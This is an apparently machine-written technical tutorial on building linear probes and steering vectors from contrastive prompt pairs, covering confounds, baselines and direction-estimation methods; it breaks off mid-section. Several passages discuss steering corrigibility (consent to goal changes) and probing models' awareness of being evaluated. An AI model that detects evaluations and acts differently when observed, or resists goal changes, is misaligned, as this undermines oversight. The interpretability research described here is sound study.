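# Linear probes and steering vectors from contrastive prompt pairs: sensitivity to small differences and noise

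## Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers can read them to learn what information the model holds about a text, or modify them to change what it writes. A common method is to give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false statement, and compare the resulting activations. The comparison yields a direction in the model's activation space. A linear probe uses such a direction to read a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to change its output.

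Linear probes and steering vectors take little compute because neither requires retraining the model. Both depend on the prompt pairs used to build them, so an accidental difference in wording, a wrong label or noise in the activations can alter the direction or weaken its effect.

The example here is the pair "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", from *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). The paper uses 240 pairs like it to track how models come to encode moral content during training. The betrayal sentence is the positive half of the pair because it has the property being studied, moral content.

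### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a transformer processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one an identifying number. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, the token's embedding, and the model adds information about the token's place in the text. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

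Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at a given position is a running total:

h = embedding + the outputs of all layers so far

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. An *activation* is the vector h at one layer and one token position. GPT-2-XL (2019) has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation. If every word of "She betrayed the woman" is a single token, the sentence produces 4 × 48 = 192 activations in that model.

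In models of this kind, attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at "She" are identical in the two example sentences at every layer. The sentences first differ at the verb, "betrayed" or "greeted". The activations at the shared token "woman" also differ, because attention has carried information forward from the verb.

A researcher therefore has to choose which token positions and layers to take activations from. Reblitz-Richardson averages over all the positions in the sentence, which mixes in the uninformative "She". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the last token, where the model has seen the whole text. Researchers usually choose a layer in the middle of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies find probes and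 steering strongest there, and that nobody has yet explained why.

### Why researchers look for directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents a property as a direction in its activation space, with the property more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. It grew out of work on word vectors, which found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used pairs of this kind to make the hypothesis precise, and connected the direction that measures a concept to the direction that changes it. The architecture gives some reason to expect such directions. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear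 operation, essentially a set of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can easily pick out a property that is represented as a direction.

The hypothesis holds for some properties but not others. For example, the models researchers have examined represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

Three numbers per activation are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at "woman" is (3, 1, 2) in the betrayal sentence and (1, 1, 3) in the greeting sentence. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, −1), the simplest estimate of a direction that this pair can provide. Now take another pair, "She robbed the woman" and "She helped the woman", and suppose it gives (1, 0, −2). *Cosine similarity* measures how far the two agree. It is the dot product of the vectors (multiply matching entries, then add) divided by the product of their lengths:

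cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here the dot product is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and each vector has length √5, so the cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The meaning of a cosine depends on the number of dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two random directions is not unusual in three dimensions. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosines of random directions cluster around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√1600 = 0.025, so 0.3 would be a clear sign that two directions have something in common, though they would still be more than 70 degrees apart.

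### Reading a property with a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes on networks that classify images. They froze the network and trained a separate linear classifier on the activations at each layer to predict the image's class. They compared the probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image model, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block they measured.

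For a property with two values, a *linear probe* computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a vector of weights, h is the activation and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score means "property present". With w = (2, 0, −1) and b = −1.5, the betrayal activation scores 6 − 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the greeting activation scores 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5. The probe gets both right.

*Accuracy* is the share of test texts that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the test includes two more sentences, "She cheated the woman", which scores 1.5, and "She thanked the woman", which scores 0.5. The probe misclassifies the "thanked" sentence, whose score should be negative, so accuracy over the four sentences is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 when the two classes are equally common.

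The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the texts, not on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, both wrongs (2.5 and 1.5) score higher than both kindnesses (0.5 and −2.5), so the AUROC is 1 although the accuracy is only 0.75. If "thanked" had scored 2 instead, it would have scored higher than "cheated", making one of the four comparisons wrong and the AUROC 0.75. Chance level is again 0.5. Comparing the two measures is useful in practice because a disturbance that raises every score by the same amount can greatly reduce accuracy without changing the AUROC.

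High probe accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract information from the activations, but the model itself may not use that information. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two. Alain and Bengio found that even the features of an untrained network, with random weights, helped their probes, reducing the error from 8% to 2% on a simple task of recognising handwritten digits.

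A poor score is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75%, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did encode the board linearly, but the first set of labels didn't match its encoding.

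### Changing behaviour with a steering vector

A *steering vector* s enters the model by addition. At a chosen layer and at one or more token positions, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + λs

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number λ is the steering strength. A larger λ pushes harder, and a negative one pushes the opposite way.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. They ran a model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the result by a strength coefficient, and added it while the model processed another prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful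 and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer brought wedding-related words into more than 90% of outputs, compared with about 2% without it. The single completion is weak evidence, but the wedding result is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the example pair, s = (2, 0, −1). Adding λs to the greeting activation (1, 1, 3) gives (2, 1, 2.5) at λ = 0.5, which the probe scores at 0. At λ = 1 it gives (3, 1, 2), which is the betrayal activation. But the model may not continue as if it had read about a betrayal, because the activations at the earlier word "greeted" are unchanged and attention in later layers can still draw on them.

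Adding λs to any activation changes the probe's score by λ(w · s), here 5λ, so the probe's response to steering is known in advance. The model's response has to be measured from its output. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) use multiple-choice questions and measure the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Suppose the prompt is "She greeted the woman", followed by a question about whether she wronged her. Without steering, "Yes" has a logit of 1 and "No" a logit of 3, so the difference is −2. With steering, the logits are 2.5 and 2, so the difference is 0.5. Steering has raised the logit difference by 2.5. Counting only these two answers, the probability of "Yes" has risen from about 12% to about 62%.

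Tan and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which hides part of the effect. They measure the average logit difference at seven steering strengths from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, fit a line, and use its slope to measure how well the vector steers.

The effect of a given λ depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary among texts of the same class, and found an average variance per entry of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A push large enough to dominate the activations in the LLaMA model would have almost no effect in the Gemma model, so they scale each push to the length of the activation it is added to. They also compare steering directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each push disturbs the model's predictions on neutral sentences. Otherwise, a direction could look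 better only because it disrupts the model more.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought reading and steering together in a field they named representation engineering. They took a direction from contrasting prompts, scored new activations by their dot product with it, and steered the model by adding it to activations or subtracting it. They cautioned that a direction that reads a property well may fail to control it, and later evidence supports this. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models, and in 59 of the 60 combinations the directions that steered best differed from the one that read best. A probe can use anything that accompanies the property in the texts, including features that have little effect on the model's output. Results about the stability of probes therefore do not necessarily apply to steering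 vectors.

### Two questions about small changes

Suppose a researcher replaces "greeted" with "thanked" in the example pair and computes the direction again. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions measures how much the direction changed. Some change is to be expected, because "betrayed" and "greeted" differ in emotional tone and in how often they occur in ordinary text, as well as in moral charge, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that models pack many features into overlapping parts of the same space, so a direction computed from a limited set of pairs can pick up other factors that happen to occur with the intended one.

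Braun computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore a reason to check how they affect behaviour, but it doesn't prove that either has failed.

Researchers can also keep the original direction fixed and test whether it still works when the input or the activation changes slightly. They measure this with accuracy, AUROC and logit difference. Tan and colleagues extract a vector under one prompt, then apply it after inserting extra instructions for the model. Reblitz-Richardson adds random numbers to the activations without changing the text or the probe.

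A disturbance e changes a probe's score by w · e, so the direction of e can matter more than its size. Adding (1, 1, 2) to the betrayal activation leaves the example probe's score at 2.5, because the changes cancel. Adding the shorter vector (−1, 0, 1.5) lowers the score from 2.5 to −1 and turns a correct answer into a wrong one. No such formula exists for steering, because the result depends on how the later layers process the altered activation.

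The same edit can fall under either question. Rewording a prompt in the contrastive pairs tests the extraction of the direction, while rewording a prompt that the model receives afterwards tests how well the finished direction still works. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For example, two sets of pairs may produce almost the same vector, but that vector may stop working when a user rephrases the request.

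## What makes two prompts a contrastive pair

A *contrastive pair* is two prompts that a researcher intends to differ in one property, such as true versus false or compliant versus refusing. It is a *minimal pair* if the texts differ in only one or a few words, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Subtracting the negative prompt's activation from the positive prompt's gives the pair's *difference vector*. This vector also reflects any unintended differences between the prompts, so much of the work of building pairs is deciding what to hold fixed.

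### Five constructions

One widely used way to build a pair is to append opposite answers to the same question. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) use multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option B is "No, I don't consent to this change." For corrigibility, the willingness to accept such changes, they end the positive prompt with the letter A and the negative prompt with B, and read the activation at that letter.

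Everything before the letter is identical, which Panickssery and colleagues argue cancels out confounding differences, but the letter itself still differs. In the earliest layers, the difference vector is little more than "A" minus "B". It can contain information about consent only after attention has moved the option's content to the letter's position. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this separation appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. The appended answer can also be a word with its own meaning. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Is the sky often blue?", where "Yes" is the honest answer and "No" the dishonest one.

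Two prompts can form a contrastive pair by differing in a single word, without including a question. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Only the final word changes within a pair, and the sentences have no full stop, so the last token is part of the changed word. In Reblitz-Richardson's moral pairs, the changed verb is in the middle of the sentence, and the probe receives the average activation over all the tokens. That average includes the verb's activation, so a probe can score well by detecting the verb.

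Negating a sentence keeps its topic and reverses its claim. Turner and colleagues subtracted "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". Their method subtracts activations at every token position, but the negative sentence is two words longer, so they pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens. If each word is one token, this lines up "talk" with "do", "about" with "not" and "weddings" with "talk", so most of the subtractions are between different words. Using only the activation at the last word of each sentence would avoid the misalignment, but the extra words could still affect that activation.

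A contrastive pair can also use opposite instructions. In one of Braun and colleagues' formats, the positive prompt tells the model to answer as someone who accepts neutral changes to its goals, and the negative prompt discourages this. Both prompts end with the same question and no answer, and the researchers read the activation at the last token, just before the model answers. That token is the same in both prompts, so any difference in its activation comes from attention to earlier tokens. However, the whole instruction varies, including its length and tone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) limits this variation by using the same prompt and template for both sides of a pair, with the behaviour either expressed or suppressed. It uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. The choice of token also matters because, as Braun and colleagues point out, producing an answer and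 continuing after one require different computations.

The loosest pairs consist of two independently written texts, such as a formal email and a text to a friend as a pair for formality. The texts can differ in almost everything besides the trait. Some of these differences, such as topic, may vary at random from pair to pair. Others tend to accompany the trait, since formal emails are usually longer than texts to friends and usually go to people the writer knows less well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses 50 pairs for each of five traits, including high versus low formality, and reads the activation at the final token.

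### What averaging removes

The distinction between differences that vary at random and differences that recur can be written as a sum. For pair number i, the difference vector is

dᵢ = c + b + eᵢ

Here c is the *intended shift*, the part due to the property under study, b is the *shared unintended difference*, which recurs in all the pairs, and eᵢ is *pair-specific noise*, the part found only in pair i. In the wedding example, c would be the change from not talking about weddings to talking about them, and b would include the effect of two missing words. If the intended shift is slightly stronger in some pairs than in others, that variation counts as part of eᵢ.

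Averaging over n pairs reduces the noise but doesn't change c or b. If the noise is independent across pairs, the length of the average noise vector falls in proportion to 1/√n, so 16 pairs reduce it to about a quarter of its length for a single pair, and 100 pairs to about a tenth.

Suppose c has length 1 and b has length 0.5, at a right angle to c. With no noise at all, the average has length √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118, and its cosine similarity with c is 1/1.118 = 0.89. That is an angle of about 27 degrees. Now add noise of length 2 to each pair, pointing in a new random direction each time. Since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, the expected cosine with c is about

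1/√(1 + 0.25 + 4/n)

This gives 0.44 for one pair, 0.82 for 16, 0.88 for 100 and 0.89 for 10,000. Adding more pairs will not raise it further.

A researcher can't detect this from the pairs alone. They observe only the difference vectors, which without noise would all be identical and point 27 degrees away from the intended direction. Testing on new pairs constructed the same way doesn't help either, because b is present in those pairs too. A probe that uses b will classify them correctly, and using b will make it appear better.

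The remedy is to give the difference behind b one sign in half of the pairs and the opposite sign in the other half, so that it becomes part of e and cancels in the average. The cancellation is exact only if the two groups are the same size. Choosing the sign by coin toss for 16 pairs might give a split of ten to six, which would leave a quarter of the original b, or 0.125 in the example.

### Randomising, matching and filtering

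For multiple-choice pairs, this means varying which letter stands for the positive answer. Tan and colleagues randomise whether the positive answer is A or B, and whether it is "Yes" or "No" when those are the options, so that the steering vector doesn't simply encode the difference between two tokens. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) likewise keeps an even split between A and B in all its training sets.

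*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this precaution. The prompts came from NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Within a pair, the setting and the behaviour stayed the same while the circumstances changed. Every prompt ended with the same lettered options, A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researchers read the activation just before the answer. For a vector from taboo to expected, the right answer was therefore C for every positive prompt and A for every negative one, so every pair also differed, unintentionally, in the answer letter.

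Gao and colleagues then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that captures the meaning should push the model towards A, and one that captures the letter should push it towards C. They measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of one answer relative to another, beyond the effect of random vectors of the same length. Under the original assignment, the gain averaged 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the gain for the original letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the change for the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. When they read the activation at the end of the scenario, before the model had processed the options, the letter effect shrank by 98%.

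Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to a small part of the vector, a component with 15.4% of the squared length that retained 96.3% of the effect. The remainder has a cosine of 0.92 with the whole vector, yet it produced only 1% of the effect. In the worked example above, b makes up 20% of the squared length of the average, so it could still produce most of an effect even though the average has a cosine of 0.89 with the intended direction. Removing the component didn't make the vectors follow the meaning any better, which suggests that a confound can't always be corrected after the direction has been computed.

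The problem doesn't appear in every model or dataset. In a fuller version of the test, which also changed the option names and the order of the rows, one of the four models followed the meanings more than the letters. The pooled results also favoured meaning on a different dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good. Randomising is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, though it doesn't remove every effect of the format. Tan and colleagues found that even with balanced training pairs, some vectors worked better when the positive answer was in a particular position, such as B for corrigibility and A for self-awareness. Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but it can't make the model equally easy to push towards both letters.

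Randomisation works for arbitrary features such as letters. Length and topic are harder to assign at random, so researchers match them within each pair. For the moral pairs in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 1,200 candidates from hand-written examples. Automated checks then rejected pairs in which one sentence was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, measured how similar the sentences were in meaning, scanned for keywords and removed duplicates. A language model also checked whether the neutral sentences really were neutral. The study used 240 of the pairs, 40 for each of six areas of morality such as care and fairness.

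In an earlier version of the dataset, some of the neutral sentences accidentally had moral content, and the results for one area, liberty and oppression, were unstable. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the instability went away after those sentences were removed.

Word overlap is a stricter form of matching. For a second set of moral pairs, Reblitz-Richardson removed common words such as "the" and required

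(content words in both sentences) / (content words in the longer list) ≥ 0.60

One pair in this set is "She offered her warm coat to the shivering child waiting in the rain" and the same sentence with "bored heir" in place of "shivering child". Each has seven content words, of which five are shared, so the overlap is 5/7 = 0.71. Changing one more content word would reduce it to 4/7 = 0.57 and disqualify the pair. Each sentence had to have between 8 and 20 words, and the two could differ in length by at most two words. Neither could contain any word from a blocklist of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder", "torture" and "stole", because these would give the answer away on their own.

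Such filters can also remove what the researcher wants to keep. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds its contrasts from lists of words associated with a target word, using GPT-4o to generate 500 pairs of lists for each contrast. Its filters reject lists that contain the target word or another form of it. A further check for near-synonyms had to be switched off for behaviours because it rejected legitimate words, such as "truthful" for honesty. About 165 of the 500 pairs passed the remaining filters.

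### Lexical floors and the transfer test

Matching only covers the differences a researcher has thought of. Researchers can also check how well a simple classifier does without access to the model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a probe that distinguishes evaluations of a model from ordinary use. On their test set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. Length and special characters therefore can't account for most of the probe's performance, but they may account for some of it, since Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the texts their probe assigned to ordinary use tended to be slightly shorter and less formatted.

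A more demanding baseline is the *lexical floor* of a set of pairs, which is the accuracy a classifier reaches from word counts alone. Reblitz-Richardson computed it with a standard method that gives less weight to words found in many of the texts, and kept both halves of each pair together in either the training or the test data. If the halves were split, the classifier could learn the words of one half and then be tested on nearly the same words with the opposite label, which would push it toward the wrong answer. Reblitz-Richardson also flipped accuracies below 0.5, so that 0.40 counted as 0.60, because a classifier that is reliably wrong has still found a cue.

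The table lists the lexical floors of four minimal-pair datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, averaged over the model's 16 layers after 36,000 steps of training.

| Dataset | Pairs | Example of the change | Lexical floor | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | 240 | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 0.86 | 0.96 |
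| Sentiment | 210 | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | 200 | "to protect her younger brother" / "to humiliate her younger brother" | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 210 | "handed the finished report" / "handed finished the report" | 0.59 | 0.77 |

A classifier can score 0.86 on unseen moral pairs, presumably because verbs like "betrayed" recur across the dataset. The syntax floor is low because swapping two words leaves the word counts unchanged. Probes also succeed earlier in training on datasets with higher floors. Mean accuracy first reached 0.70 at step 1,000 for the moral pairs, 2,000 for sentiment, 5,000 for the compositional pairs and 6,000 for syntax. Reblitz-Richardson concludes only that morally loaded words become easy to separate from neutral ones at step 1,000, although a researcher who had only the moral dataset might conclude that the model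 acquires a sense of morality almost at once.

The compositional pairs address this problem. They keep the main action the same and change one or two mild words whose moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence. There are 50 pairs in each of four constructions:

- The motive changes: someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother.
- The recipient changes: someone gives his last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger.
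- The consequence changes: someone keeps a secret to keep his sister "safe" or "hurt".
- The role changes: a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

A word-count classifier scores above chance even on these pairs, because the changed word is always a potential cue. Reblitz-Richardson therefore doesn't require it to score 0.5 and relies mainly on a transfer test. A probe is trained on three of the constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words. In the fully trained model, the probe's accuracy on the unseen construction averaged 0.848 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.598 for the word-count classifier. When the probe was trained and tested on all four constructions, using separate pairs for training and testing, its accuracy was 0.858, only 0.01 higher than on unseen constructions.

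These results rule out a probe that has memorised particular words, but they don't by themselves support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the model works out moral significance from context. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant words, and a language model's activations are likely to reflect that. A probe could learn pleasantness from three constructions and apply it to the fourth. The word-count classifier can't do this because it treats words as unrelated to each other. A baseline built from word embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

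The recipient pairs are some evidence against this explanation. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but appears in the moral sentence, so a probe for pleasantness should tend to get such pairs wrong. Accuracy on that construction, as on the others, was at least 0.80. The model also had to learn whatever the probe uses, since transfer accuracy before training was 0.55, close to chance. Reblitz-Richardson did not test paraphrased sentences, which would show whether the result depends on the phrasing.

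### How close the two texts should be

Very small sets of pairs can be useful if the two halves of each pair match closely. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs from earlier work to study whether models represent the difference between an evaluation and ordinary use. Each pair contains the same task with two framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and the halves match in style, length and topic. The researchers averaged the 16 difference vectors at the last token, then scored new texts by their dot product with this average. The new texts were real user conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark, and neither source was used to build the pairs.

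In all six models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. That score is modest, and choosing the best of many layers inflates it. At several layers the scores fell below chance, and in the largest model the last-token probe worked only in the earliest layers. Still, 16 pairs were enough to find a direction that generalized to quite different texts. Heidari and colleagues argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on superficial features of the test texts, because the pairs hold style and content fixed. This is reasonable for length and topic, which can't affect b if they don't differ within the pairs, but it doesn't cover the framing words. If "AI" appears mostly on the evaluation side, the direction may partly represent talking to a machine.

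Making the two prompts in a pair more alike removes confounds, but it can also weaken the signal. The accuracy of the averaged direction depends on the length of b relative to c. If a tighter design halves both, the angle between the average and the intended direction stays the same, but the smaller c is harder to find among the noise. With noise of length 2 in each pair, reducing the average noise to a quarter of c takes 64 pairs when c has length 1 and 256 when it has length 0.5. Closer texts usually have less pair-specific noise as well, so researchers have to measure the net effect, which could go either way.

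Making the two prompts in a pair more alike helps only up to a point. The pairs built on "betrayed" and "greeted" have the highest lexical floor of the four datasets because a single word carries the whole cue. Spreading the cue over more of the sentence requires changing more words, which conflicts with the overlap rule. Reblitz-Richardson needed about five rounds of rewriting to satisfy both demands in the compositional set. Probe accuracy was also lower on that set than on the simple moral pairs, perhaps because the model represents such distinctions less clearly or because averaging over all the tokens blurs them.

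Varying the prompts across pairs can remove confounds that remain even when the two prompts within each pair are closely matched. The 100 pairs of the type "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" vary the subject, so anything peculiar to chefs averages away. But every pair uses the same two words, "happy" and "sad". Any difference between them other than the emotion, such as how often each occurs in ordinary text, is part of b, and adding another thousand subjects would not reduce it. Alternating between "happy", "cheerful" and "delighted" on one side and "sad", "gloomy" and "miserable" on the other would turn much of that difference into noise that averaging can remove.

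## How a direction is computed from the pairs

The pairs produce two groups of activations, one positive and one negative. Several methods compute a single direction from these groups, and they can give quite different results on the same data. An example with four pairs and two numbers per activation shows why. Suppose the positive texts are true statements and the negative texts are false ones. The two texts in each pair are equally formal, but some pairs are more formal than others.

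| Pair | Positive activation | Negative activation | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (formal) | (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) |
| 2 (informal) | (−1, −3) | (−5, −3) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (4, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (4, 0) |

Truth raises the first number by 4. Formality, which is unrelated to truth, raises or lowers both numbers together, so within each class the activations have a variance of 9 along the diagonal and only 1 across it.

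### Difference in means

The simplest method averages the difference vectors:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the two activations of pair i, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the two groups. In the example, the means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so v = (4, 0).

The two forms of the formula are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter, so the pairing doesn't affect the result. If we swap the negative activations of pairs 1 and 2, their difference vectors become (10, 6) and (−2, −6), but the average over all four pairs is still (4, 0). Braun points out that the pairing does affect the *directional agreement*, which is the mean cosine similarity between the individual difference vectors and their average. In the example, the swap lowers it from 1 to 0.64.

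Matched pairs are still useful because they give both groups the same mix of formal and informal texts. Without the formal false statement (1, 3), the negative mean would be (−3, −1) and the direction would be (5, 1), which partly reflects formality.

The main problem with this method is that averaging does not remove b, the unintended difference that the pairs share. Averaging also gives incorrect pairs the same weight as correct ones, although a more robust average can limit their effect.

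### The first principal component

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Zou and colleagues used it to extract directions from difference vectors. The standard calculation subtracts the average difference d̄ from each difference vector and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)ᵀ

The component is the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀCu. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to choose which direction counts as positive.

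Subtracting the average removes whatever all the pairs have in common, which includes the intended shift if the pairs are labelled correctly. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe the extreme case, in which every difference vector is the same, so nothing varies and the first principal component is undefined. The original four pairs are an example. After the swap, the differences vary only along the diagonal, so the first principal component is (1, 1), the direction of formality. Without the subtraction, the intended shift would stay in the calculation, but the first component of the swapped pairs would still be about 33 degrees from the truth direction.

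The method is therefore most vulnerable to a large unintended difference that varies from pair to pair. Randomising the answer letters protects a difference in means, but it also creates such a difference, because the letter becomes a large source of variation among the difference vectors.

### Discriminant analysis and logistic regression

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts the difference in means for the spread within each class:

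w = Σ_W⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The within-class covariance Σ_W records how the activations vary around the mean of their own class. In the example,

Σ_W = [5 4; 4 5] and w = (20/9, −16/9)

The direction is that of (5, −4), about 39 degrees from the difference in means. The two directions classify the statements differently:

| Direction | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | Accuracy with threshold 0 |
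|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 5, −1, 3, 1 | 1, −5, −1, −3 | 0.75 |
| LDA, (5, −4) | 13, 7, 19, 1 | −7, −13, −1, −19 | 1.00 |

The negative weight cancels most of formality's effect on the LDA score. A formal text adds 3 to both numbers, which changes the score by 15 − 12 = 3, while truth changes it by 20. Along the difference in means, formality also changes the score by 3, but truth changes it by only 4.

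LDA needs a good estimate of the covariance. A model with 4,096 numbers per activation has a covariance matrix with more than 16 million entries, and a few hundred pairs can't determine them. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, the matrix doesn't even have an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the covariance matters (it is unrelated to the steering strength). A very large λ gives the difference in means, and smaller values move the direction towards LDA.

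Logistic regression learns the weights by trial and error. It converts a score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + t))

where t sets the threshold, and adjusts w and t to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Im and Li show that when w starts at zero and the classes are the same size, the first adjustment moves w exactly along the difference in means. Later adjustments weight each activation by the probability that the probe still gives to the wrong answer. Activations near the boundary or on the wrong side of it come to dominate, which makes the method sensitive to wrong labels.

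If a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side. In the example, its direction is (2, −1), about 27 degrees from the difference in means. The four activations nearest the boundary determine this direction, so small movements of the other four don't change it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) warn in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression can miss the direction of truth even when no other feature is correlated with truth in the data. A feature whose direction isn't at a right angle to the truth direction, like formality here, is enough to tilt the probe.

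### Contrast-consistent search

The difference in means, LDA and logistic regression all require a label for each activation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) to find a truth direction without labels. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records an activation for each. One of the two answers must be true, but CCS doesn't use labels that identify which one.

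The first step is normalisation. Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". If the difference vector is always "Yes" minus "No", it has the form

dᵢ = sᵢc + b + eᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is true and −1 if "No" is true. The shared difference b comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Normalisation turns the difference vector into

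(sᵢ − s̄)c + (eᵢ − ē)

where s̄ and ē are averages over the pairs. This removes b completely. It leaves c intact if "Yes" is the true answer to half of the questions, because s̄ is then zero. If "Yes" is the true answer to 99% of them, s̄ is 0.98, and the truth difference in those pairs shrinks to 2% of its size. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still use this normalisation, and they list unbalanced training data as one of the main challenges for unsupervised methods.

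The second step trains a probe that gives each normalised activation a probability of being true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half, the loss for one pair is

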